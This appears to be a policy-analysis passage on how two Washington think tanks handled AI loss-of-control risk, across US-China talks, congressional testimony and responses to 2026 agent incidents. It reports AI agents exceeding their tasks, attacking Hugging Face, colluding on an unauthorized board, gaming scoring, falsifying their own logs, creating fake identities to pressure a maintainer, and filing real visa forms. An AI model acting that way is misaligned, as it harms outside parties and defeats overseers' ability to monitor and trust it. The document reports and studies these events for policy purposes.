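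American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not meet again in that format while Biden was president. Their public accounts of the meeting mainly covered misuse and competition, with little about dangers that both countries might face from their own AI systems.

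On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They thereby ruled out a very grave form of passive loss of control, handing that decision to a machine. The United States gave up nothing because it had adopted the same policy in 2022, but China had not made the commitment before.

The agreement covers the decision but not the information behind it. People also controlled the weapons in 1988, when the Aegis system misidentified an Iranian airliner. A president with ten minutes to assess an AI system's warning of an attack would be in a worse position than the ship's officers were. This matters because China's armed forces were seeking AI for command, control and communications, according to CSET's study of their tenders, *China's Military AI Wish List*. Neither government can easily inspect how the other uses such AI.

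The 2023 workshop paper that two CSET researchers helped write suggested hotlines and sharing information about incidents, and *Decoding Intentions* recommended costly signals. These measures were mainly meant to keep one government from misreading another. At CSIS, by contrast, Allen's DeepSeek paper calls for tighter controls and better enforcement and does not propose talks with Beijing. That paper was about export controls, but Allen and Adamson had not discussed China in their plans for the safety institutes either.

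Events in 2026 moved faster than this research. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former US officials argued that the talks would serve the national interest by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument is a shrewd way to win support for safety talks from people who care mainly about beating China, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

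AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and fears of catastrophic risk to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House on September 24. They launched a formal dialogue on AI but left the hardest disputes, from Taiwan to technology competition, unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

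They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pursued with Chinese officials the weekend before. The White House used Trump's term, "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese State Council, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" and said "in November". The two versions otherwise match closely, including the stated purpose of exchanging views on "risks and benefits".

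The channel resembles the hotline on the 2023 workshop's list and has the same weaknesses. The other side may not answer, and the workshop never settled which model behavior would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

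Four days after the summit, CSIS published *Takeaways from the Trump-Xi White House Summit* (Thakker 2026), its experts' assessment of what the meeting meant for the future of US–China relations. Brookings held a narrower event in November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, on the dialogue and the incident channel.

In *Tracking AI Chips*, which CSET published in September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared ways to check where advanced chips are, so that officials can catch smugglers. The two methods they judged best were physical inspection and a cheaper one, which sends a chip a signal and times its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent cannot have come from more than about 1,500 kilometers away. This method could also help if Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit the pace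 of frontier AI, as the lab employees' letter in July had asked them to prepare for, because each would need to know roughly where the other's large collections of chips were. However, China is unlikely to accept a tool designed to stop chips being smuggled into China unless it can use the tool on American chips too.

The most useful definition for the incident channel came from US agencies, in their October guidance on "SI control incidents". If Washington and Beijing adopted something similar, each would have to report escapes from its own country's labs to the other. That would mean admitting a failure to its main rival, and perhaps revealing how capable its unreleased models were.

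## Testimony to Congress

Researchers from both centers also testified to Congress about China and AI risk. Loss of control over AI was prominent in only one of the four hearings described here, in September 2024, when senators wanted to know what people inside AI companies believed. It barely came up in two later hearings about Chinese theft, though Toner managed to raise it.

Committees choose the subject and invite witnesses who suit it, so a witness who talks only about drones or trade secrets may be doing what the committee asked. Witnesses also speak for themselves, as both Allen and Toner told senators. The examples they choose and the points they raise unprompted are better evidence of their priorities than the hearing's subject, especially when a witness makes the same point to committees with different interests.

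### Threats from advanced technology, September 2023

Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, and Gregory C. Allen of CSIS testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, along with Jeff Alstott of RAND. According to the official transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, said she wanted AI that criminals could not easily abuse and that "cannot easily behave in unexpected ways". Her remarks gave the witnesses an opportunity to discuss both misuse and loss of control.

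Allen's prepared statement was entirely about misuse. He argued that technology keeps making dangerous activities cheaper and simpler. One of his examples was the 2016 battle for Mosul, when the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month, about 100 of them to deliver explosives, with drones that typically cost $650. His other two examples were engineered pathogens and forged video.

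Murdick advised senators to rank threats by who might carry them out, how severe they would be and how much time was left to plan. He brought up superintelligent systems himself and called them hard to plan for because none existed and nobody really knew how to build one. He wanted research and monitoring that would show when this changed. He treated quantum computers as more urgent, though they also lay in the future, and wanted the government to start replacing vulnerable encryption at once. The difference is reasonable, since replacement encryption algorithms were available and nobody had an equivalent remedy for an AI system that resists control.

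Hassan then asked Murdick whether computer hardware could prevent powerful AI from behaving in unintended ways while running critical infrastructure. Murdick said he knew of no clear way to do this and that it needed basic research. He expected AI to work in teams with people in the near future, and suggested licensing users, much as states license drivers, so that they would know when to believe a system. Licensing might reduce passive loss of control, but it would do little about a model that deliberately misled a licensed user.

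When Senator Mitt Romney asked how much time the government had, Murdick said there was no time to lose in collecting information about current harms. For "things like Skynet", the rogue military AI in the *Terminator* films, he thought "we got some time", though he said he did not want to minimize the threat. He proposed incident reporting, stronger auditing, a review of agencies' existing powers and perhaps a new oversight body whose budget would grow in stages. These are all general measures, like those in CSET's 2021 brief on accidents.

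When Hassan asked the witnesses at the end what the hearing had missed, Allen proposed that Congress consider a new agency, or a new office within an existing one, for general-purpose AI. He thought existing regulators could handle a system built for one task, but not a chatbot that gives advice on medicine, finance and submarine design. He expected the problem to get harder as AI improved. Computers that double in speed every two years become about 1,000 times faster in 20 years, and he said AI had been improving faster than that. He had just hired staff to write a detailed proposal.

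He did not say that such a system might act against its operators. Earlier he had compared AI to electricity, which caused fires and killed workers until companies and government agencies made it safe. The comparison supports gradual safety work, but it holds only if people can see the accidents and learn from them. When Allen and Adamson published their proposals for AI safety institutes a year later, most of the institutes they described had no regulatory powers.

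Alstott was more specific about the models themselves. He wanted independent assessors to examine frontier models before training, during training and just before release, and the government to be able to hold back unsafe ones. He also recommended research on interpretability, the study of how models make decisions. So a witness from a security think tank could discuss the models' own behavior at this hearing and stay on topic.

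### A forum on doomsday scenarios, December 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of AI Insight Forums that autumn, closed meetings with outside experts who submitted written statements. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET wrote theirs for the December 6 forum, "Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios". Its subject was closer to loss of control than that of any other event covered here.

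Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, wrote mostly about China. They were answering colleagues, Toner among them, whom they cited for the argument that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down temporarily for safety's sake. Hannas and Chang called this reasonable but doubted that the lead would last, for four reasons:

1. The best Chinese language models were not far behind Western ones.
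2. China could win by applying AI well, without having the best algorithms.
3. It was very good at acquiring foreign technology, by legal and illegal means.
4. It was funding other routes to human-level AI, which outsiders had mostly ignored.

They proposed a national center to track rivals' AI progress through published sources. They wrote that China has about 100,000 people monitoring foreign science and technology, while the United States probably has fewer than 100 analysts with the language skills to monitor China's.

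Hannas and Chang connected this proposal to safety through the "calibration problem", the question of how fast to run and at what risk. A government that knows its rival is far behind can be careful. By the same reasoning, evidence that China was moving quickly would justify taking more risks. They named no danger that would justify slowing down even if China did not. They acknowledged having no solution to AI safety, and thought that letting China move first was at least as dangerous.

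Hannas and Chang's statement is a clear case of absorption, because the forum was about catastrophic risk and they treated safety mainly as a question of how fast the United States should compete. As China specialists, they had good reason to write about what they knew. The exchange with Toner's side also shows that CSET's researchers disagreed in front of senators about how to treat safety.

### What insiders believe, September 2024

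On September 17, 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". It invited Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, along with former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she said that her views were her own.

She focused on AGI, or AI roughly as smart as a human, where she saw the widest gap between AI companies and Washington. Inside the companies it was "an entirely serious goal", though outsiders often treated it as science fiction or marketing. Many people at the companies expected to reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

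Toner then said that many chief executives and respected experts in AI thought it possible, even likely, that people would be "unable to control" AI smarter than themselves, with disastrous results. Some meant human extinction, while others meant that people would hand over more and more decisions to machines until they no longer controlled their own future. These outcomes correspond to active and passive loss of control, although Toner did not use those terms. She quoted Altman's description of the bad case as "lights out for all of us" and an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe.

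Toner reported other people's beliefs about AGI, so senators could accept her testimony without having to judge the forecasts. She said she did not know how soon AGI would arrive or how hard it would be to control. She pointed to the billions of dollars and thousands of talented people that companies were devoting to it. That investment is good evidence that insiders expect to build very capable systems, but it is not evidence that those systems will escape control, and the people predicting that had no settled science to base it on.

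Her own argument was that companies were badly prepared partly because nobody had a reliable way to measure progress or risk. She called current safety methods, such as training a chatbot not to say certain things, "bandaids" that would probably fail as systems became smarter. She also said that competition and the need for investors pushed companies to hurry, and that at some of them the amount of safety work depended on the launch date.

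#### Her recommendations

Toner proposed six measures that she called basic building blocks, plus a seventh to prepare for more capable AI:

1. **Transparency.** Developers of high-stakes systems would disclose information about training data, tests, risk management, real-world incidents and the AI they use internally. They would also share safety cases, their arguments for why a system is safe enough. Congress would write into law the reporting rule for advanced models that the Commerce Department had just proposed.
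2. **Research.** Federal agencies would fund work on measuring AI and making it safe.
3. **Audits.** Some systems would need an independent audit, and a federal authority could license the auditors.
4. **Whistleblowers.** Employees would get legal channels for safety concerns that existing law does not cover.
5. **Expertise.** The government would hire technical staff more easily and give agencies such as NIST enough money.
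6. **Liability.** Congress would clarify who pays when AI causes harm.
7. **Stronger oversight later.** Congress would start developing rules that it could tighten as AI advanced. Toner cited if-then commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if its models reach specific abilities.

Toner presented these measures as useful against present-day harms too, and most of them would make sense even if AI always obeyed its operators. The research funding and the disclosures about internal use relate most directly to controlling AI. She wrote that people's limited ability to understand and control AI systems "lies at the root of many of AI's risks and harms".

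#### How senators responded

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, had already said in his opening remarks that AI as smart as people would be able to deceive and manipulate them (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He and Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, were already drafting a framework that would license companies developing high-risk AI, create an independent oversight body and make developers liable for harm.

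Blumenthal asked Toner what she meant by writing that internal safeguards were fragile "when money is on the line". She answered that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She said that depended on how fast the company's research progressed, and that she had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right.

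Dick Durbin asked whether officials could regulate a technology they did not understand. John Kennedy asked whether companies should tell people when they are talking to a machine. Amy Klobuchar asked about journalism and election deepfakes, and Alex Padilla asked about the US AI Safety Institute's new testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the first six questioners asked how people might lose control of an AI system.

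Hawley also asked why competition with China should not stop Congress from regulating. Toner called the China argument "an all-purpose excuse". She said that China regulated its own AI industry heavily, and that light rules that made consumers trust AI need not slow American companies. Allen and Adamson similarly argued that autumn that safety would speed up adoption.

#### William Saunders's testimony

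William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there, on the team that studied how to control advanced AI. He was more direct than Toner. "No one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled", he wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). He thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years.

Unlike Toner, Saunders also explained a mechanism. Because training rewards AI systems for *appearing* to do the right thing, a sufficiently capable one might find new ways to manipulate its supervisors, or hide its misbehavior until the company had put it to use. CSET's primer had covered this weakness in human feedback in one sentence. OpenAI had created the Superalignment team to solve the problem, but the team's leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources, and the team no longer existed.

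Saunders's proposed remedies, which overlapped with Toner's, were protection for whistleblowers, independent testing before and after release, and a new oversight organization. He attached an open letter from current and former AI company employees that listed "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems" among the risks. Toner's testimony was better suited than Saunders's to a senator who doubted the danger, but Saunders's was more useful to one who wanted to understand it.

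### Trade secrets, May 2025

On May 7, 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on trade secrets and "the Global AI Arms Race". Its chair, Darrell Issa, opened by warning against making companies disclose trade secrets "under the guise of transparency", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). Toner testified, as did Benjamin Jensen, who directed the Futures Lab at CSIS.

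Toner argued that the government had critical national security interests both in protecting AI companies' secrets and, in the words of CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, in "understanding and monitoring the technology being built inside leading U.S. AI companies". She told members that these interests rarely conflicted, because thieves want a model's weights and the methods behind it, whereas the public mostly needs test results, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, and facts about how it uses AI itself. Where the interests did conflict, companies could inform the government through secure channels or admit auditors bound to secrecy.

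Toner's spoken statement mentioned AGI and superintelligence but not the possibility of losing control of them. When Representative Thomas Massie asked what the government should do, she praised voluntary testing at the US AI Safety Institute. She named the dangers as bioweapons, hacking and "other threats". UCLA professor John Villasenor had already said he disagreed that AI was an existential threat to humanity, and Toner did not respond to this. She had good tactical reasons not to, since she had five minutes to speak and the hearing was about trade secrets.

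Jensen described a race to lead in "agentic AI", systems that work together and influence people's decisions, and said the winner would shape the rules of the international order. He wanted stronger intellectual property laws, protection for AI companies as critical infrastructure, and possibly offensive cyber operations against thieves. He called Chinese firms' copying of American models "intellectual looting". Toner replied that many American developers also trained models on other models' outputs, and that DeepSeek had genuinely innovated. Jensen called export controls futile, but Toner thought they were showing signs of great success.

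Jensen volunteered one observation about the models' behavior, that DeepSeek's model tended to recommend escalation when his lab tested AI on 400 foreign policy scenarios. He treated this mainly as a Chinese weakness that the United States could exploit, but he also wanted independent groups to run such tests on American companies' models because he trusted neither government nor industry to do it alone. Jensen did not make the connection, but an official's reliance on a model that favors escalation could lead to passive loss of control.

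### Distillation, April 2026

The full Senate Judiciary Committee invited Toner to a hearing called "Stealth Stealing" on April 22, 2026. In the committee's *Grassley Sounds the Alarm on Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2026), its chair, Chuck Grassley, described the subject as the "alarming, persistent and pervasive threat" that China posed to American intellectual property.

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) is mostly about distillation. American companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but their terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

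Toner thought the evidence of distillation was strong but was unsure how much distillation mattered. Copying a model's answers can help a rival produce training data, but it does not give them the model itself. Someone who stole the weights would have the model's full abilities without paying for the research or training. Companies also leak valuable methods when employees change jobs, and hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data. She warned that rules aimed only at distillation could make American products harder to use or take staff away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks.

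She mainly proposed that the government and companies share more information about threats, and that the Justice Department clarify that companies could cooperate on defense without breaking antitrust law. She also wanted companies to be freer to vet and monitor staff with access to secrets, without shutting out the foreign researchers American AI depends on.

Toner raises loss of control in a section headed "An Aside", where she lists severe risks that AI companies themselves describe: sophisticated cyberattacks, bioterrorism by amateurs, and AI "potentially evading human control entirely". She does not explain the last risk, but she warns of an "intelligence explosion" and wants companies to disclose how far they have automated their research so that one could not happen in secret.

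The aside was relevant to the rest of her testimony because companies could cite theft as a reason to tell the government nothing, and she argued that they must not. She ended her recommendations by asking Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley had sponsored.

When Senator Durbin asked whether the government should be more involved in AI development, Toner recalled telling an earlier hearing how "deadly serious" companies were that "they don't know if they'll be able to control the machines they create", according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing on Chinese IP* (2026). Durbin had not asked about control, so her answer is good evidence of what she wanted senators to remember.

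Hawley later returned to Toner's answer and asked whether beating China would be worth it if AI companies displaced millions of workers and destroyed intellectual property rights. Toner told him that, as things stood, the winner of any US-China AI race "is the AI". She wanted the American industry to stay ahead, she said, but not "at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet". Hawley was mostly worried about jobs and intellectual property, but Toner's answer turned competition with China, a subject on which the committee already wanted to act, into an argument about control of AI.

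CSET included both of Toner's remarks in its press release about the hearing, although the hearing's official subject was Chinese theft. CSET chose which of her words to publicize, though she led the center by then.

### Which proposals survived the change of subject

Toner's three appearances allow a comparison of one person's requests across subjects. All three were before Judiciary committees or their subcommittees, so differences in jurisdiction explain little of the variation in her requests. The entries for 2025 come from her spoken testimony.

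| Proposal | September 2024 | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of companies' internal use of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent auditors | Required for some systems | Option for sensitive information | Option for sensitive information |
| Disclosure about training data | Yes | "Not necessarily" | Full datasets too sensitive |
| Funding for safety research | Yes | No | No |
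| Clearer liability for harm | Yes | No | No |
| Threat information for companies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closer vetting of staff | No | Yes | Yes |

The missing research funding matters most for loss of control. Toner had traced many of AI's dangers to people's limited ability to understand and control it, and research was her most direct remedy. Research does not prevent theft, so it had no natural place in hearings on that subject. The focus on theft also seems to have affected a detail of her transparency proposal. She had included training data in 2024 but declined to defend its inclusion when Representative Jamie Raskin brought it up in 2025.

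The two proposals she made every time she testified are the best evidence of her own priorities. Both would help outsiders learn what happens inside AI companies before a product reaches customers, when a loss of control could go unnoticed. She had asked for disclosure of internal use ten months before CSET's workshop on automated AI research, so the idea did not come from the workshop. But disclosure only informs the government. In 2024 she also proposed rules that Congress could tighten as AI advanced, which would have let officials act on what they learned, but she did not repeat that proposal in 2025 or 2026.

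## Responses to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In April 2026, Toner had to bring up the control of AI herself at a Senate hearing about Chinese theft. Three months later, AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked an outside company, and members of Congress soon proposed laws about it. Researchers at both centers responded within weeks. Toner wrote about the risks of powerful models inside the companies that build them, while CSIS mostly described failures of cybersecurity and containment. A House bill went further and defined loss of control, but it excluded anything that happens in a test.

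### What happened in July

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, roughly 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, starting on July 11. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published after they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scoring.

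Agents recognized in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They admitted that their wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

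METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Toner and CSIS had both described the break-ins as an attempt to get the answers, as OpenAI first had. METR published its report on August 26, a month after Toner's op-ed and two days after CSIS's event, so both centers first responded without the best evidence about why the agents did it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between July 25 and 28. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer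 refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm.

### Toner on models inside companies

On July 24, three days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, Toner called on the company to share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In her July 28 op-ed, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and still did not know how to prevent one. The public learned of the hack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

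Toner saw a gap in policies that focus on a model's release date. By then the White House was effectively requiring safety tests before companies released their most advanced models, but the tests did not cover what companies did with those models before release. She compared AI companies to banks, chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, whose regulators oversee internal operations as well as products.

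Toner also attributed the agents' behavior to AI agents' strong tendency toward reward hacking, which means reaching a goal in a way its author did not intend, sometimes by cheating. Her examples included agents that renamed files to mislead human testers and others that covered their tracks. The CSET primers had described the same weakness in chatbots that learn to please their raters, but had not suggested that it could lead to a break-in.

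Her first proposal was simple. Companies would take the tests they already run before a release and run them regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models they have in-house. In the longer term, she suggested three practices from other industries:

- resident examiners, government staff who work inside major banks
- levels of protection that rise with the danger, as in biological research
- rules that require companies to report incidents

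Quarterly tests would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during a test. More testing gives agents more chances to escape unless companies also secure the test environments. One of the two OpenAI models was already public, so the danger was not limited to unreleased systems. But officials would learn from regular tests what systems a company has before it decides to release anything, and in July they had no right to know.

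### Mehta's commentary and the CSIS event

On August 24, CSIS published Mehta's *Out of Bounds*, whose subtitle is about how the US government should respond to "AI agent containment failures". CSIS called the attack a "cyber incident" in its summary, but Mehta blamed regulation as well as the labs. The attack was also a documented case of harm, the standard he had used to defend state AI laws.

CSIS held a two-hour public event the same day with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organization. CSIS's announcement, *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), presented the Hugging Face attack as one of several, since Anthropic, Meta and the British institute had reported similar incidents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, gave the keynote. Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face described the attack, and Mehta moderated a panel with Toner, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI,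 and Matt Pearl, who directs CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program.

According to the published time stamps for CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, the panel spent about 12 of its 55 minutes on incident reporting, including how to enforce it and prevent its abuse. Two segments on liability, covering crimes committed by AI agents and legal protection for companies, took almost six minutes together. Competition between the United States and China took less than four minutes, a small share for an institute whose AI work centers on competition. This suggests that Mehta did not try to make the discussion about China.

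CSIS invited a legislator, a policy manager from the company that had been attacked, a lawyer and two think tank directors to speak, but no researcher who studies why models behave as they do. The speakers were therefore better qualified to discuss who should report an incident and who should pay for it than whether better training could have stopped the agents from attacking.

### Who recommended what

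Arnold made the most complete set of recommendations. He called voluntary reports from companies insufficient, according to LawAI (2026), and wanted mandatory reporting with the power to investigate, more visibility into how companies use their own models, and a government ready to respond. In July, he and a colleague had already used the attack to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Reynolds asked for standardized disclosure.

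According to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), Subramanyam told the CSIS audience that he hoped to add explicit containment guidelines to the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill. The bill assumed that companies would contain their models but did not prescribe how.

The table compares these proposals and those in Toner's op-ed with the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23.

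| Proposal | Who made it | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Arnold (mandatory), Reynolds (standardized), Toner (as a longer-term option) | Within 15 days, but not for tests |
| Power to investigate | Arnold | Yes, with subpoenas |
| Visibility into internal use | Toner (regular tests), Arnold | No |
| Resident examiners | Toner | No |
| Government ability to respond | Arnold | Yes, through emergency orders |
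| Containment rules | Subramanyam | No |
| Liability for harm | Panel topic, with no proposal credited to a speaker | Fines for breaking the act only |

Toner had asked Congress in 2024 to clarify who pays when AI causes harm, but she left liability out of the op-ed.

#### The emergency shutdown bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. After an incident, the department could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

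The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, undermines a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gets access to its own weights without permission. Like the October guidance on control incidents, the definition covers a system that people notice and stop at once. The bill also covers a system that hides its actions from a monitor, which is close to what METR's investigators found in the altered transcripts.

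But the definition applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agent that targeted the software project were all taking part in tests. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others, and one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out.

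A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack would still have to be reported, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and another company's live servers are not one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so a company could reasonably believe it had nothing to report.

The dates partly explain the mismatch. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Virtualization Review (2026), so Lieu and Moran wrote the exemption without this case in mind. They cited the attack when they introduced the bill but left the exemption in place. The exemption has a good purpose, because evaluators deliberately provoke dangerous behavior and would do so less if every alarming result triggered a federal emergency. A narrower exemption could cover what happens inside a test but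 not what a model does to outsiders.

An emergency order might also have come too late. Most of the agents' activity was over by July 13, and OpenAI did not publicly identify its models until July 21. Shutdown powers are more useful against a system that keeps running for weeks or one that many customers use.

#### The risk that companies will hide incidents

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would report an incident to the same department that could order it to shut down its product. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, warned that companies might hide vulnerabilities if they feared that a report would bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compared the problem to product recalls, where firms often learn of a defect first and need both reasons to disclose it and consequences if they don't. Buie-Moltz (2026) reported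 both views in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

Lieu and Moran's bill would give some protection to companies that report incidents. The department would have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, and nonpublic information in a report would stay exempt from public records laws. These provisions would not help with incidents that a company has not noticed.

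The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the same day as the Kill Switch Act, is closer to what Toner and Arnold wanted. It would require independent safety evaluations throughout a model's life, including training, as well as audits and reports of critical safety incidents. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* says existing state laws probably would not have required OpenAI to report the attack, because it likely fell below their thresholds.

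### Cybersecurity, containment or control

People described the July events as a cybersecurity breach, because someone broke into a computer system; as a containment failure, because a model got out of the environment where its developer had put it; and as a control problem, because AI agents pursued something their operators did not want.

CSIS mostly used the first two. Toner used all three, describing a cyber attack by models that had "escaped confinement" and developers who do not know whether they will be able to steer their AI systems. Wijk and colleagues called such events "misalignment incidents". CNAS put alignment science first among its four recommended priorities, ahead of managing risks inside companies and improving the flow of information.

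"Containment failure" describes the Hugging Face case better than the British one. LawAI listed Britain's AISI among the organizations that had announced containment failures, but AISI wrote that no model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed test environment. AISI staff had deliberately allowed internet access, and the agent misused it.

The security vocabulary doesn't fit a case from October, in which an AI system did something no one had asked it to do, but no defenses failed. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

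#### The case for the security vocabulary

Describing an attack as a cybersecurity failure has practical advantages. Agencies such as CISA already help the victims of hackers, and companies know how to investigate an intrusion. Lawmakers can write rules about unauthorized access without first deciding whether a model has goals. Lieu and Moran took this approach when they placed their loss-of-control provisions in the law that governs CISA. The description fits criminal law less well, because hacking offenses generally require a person who intended to break in. That may be why the CSIS panel discussed crimes committed by agents.

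Ordinary security measures also worked in July, when Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack and a human reviewer rejected the malicious code in the British case. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argued that the labs' test environments were faulty and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. In September, Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that security experts thought established controls could largely manage the threat.

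Describing the break-ins in security terms also keeps attention on the company. A July commentary in Lawfare objected that OpenAI's account of models so capable that they escaped was half apology and half advertisement, and ignored the possibility of negligence. Talk of a model slipping out of control can make a preventable mistake sound like a technical achievement. AISI's report supports this point, since AISI admitted to misconfigured tasks and to having no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

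#### The objection

The main objection is that a stronger barrier doesn't change how the model behaves. The agents in OpenAI's test recognized that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. In the British test, misconfigured tasks explain only part of the behavior, because in some runs an agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. A company could fix its test environment and still sell an agent with the same tendencies to customers who give it internet access on purpose.

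Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt thought that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Verma wrote in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 3, 2026) that the labs had quickly tightened security after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control lagged behind AI capabilities. Detection is harder when agents falsify their own records, because investigators rely on those records.

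METR's proposal for finding the cause shows how describing the attack differently can change the investigation. According to The Decoder, METR called for independent investigators who could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. An investigator who thinks of the attack as an intrusion would study the network and might never ask what the models had learned in training.

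Neither July case meets a strict definition of loss of control, since people noticed and stopped the agents. Describing the cases in security terms is more useful for deciding what a company should repair first, and it gives officials powers they can use now, but it is a poor way to predict what the next model will do. The security and loss-of-control descriptions are compatible, and Toner used both in a short op-ed.

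### What a response to one incident can show

Many Washington groups that work on AI wrote about the Hugging Face attack that summer, including CNAS, IAPS and LawAI, so what CSIS and CSET emphasized is better evidence of their priorities than the fact that they wrote about it. Toner had asked for disclosure of companies' internal use of AI in all three of her earlier appearances before Congress, so the attack gave her an example for a position she already held. In the op-ed she asked for regular tests as well as disclosure.

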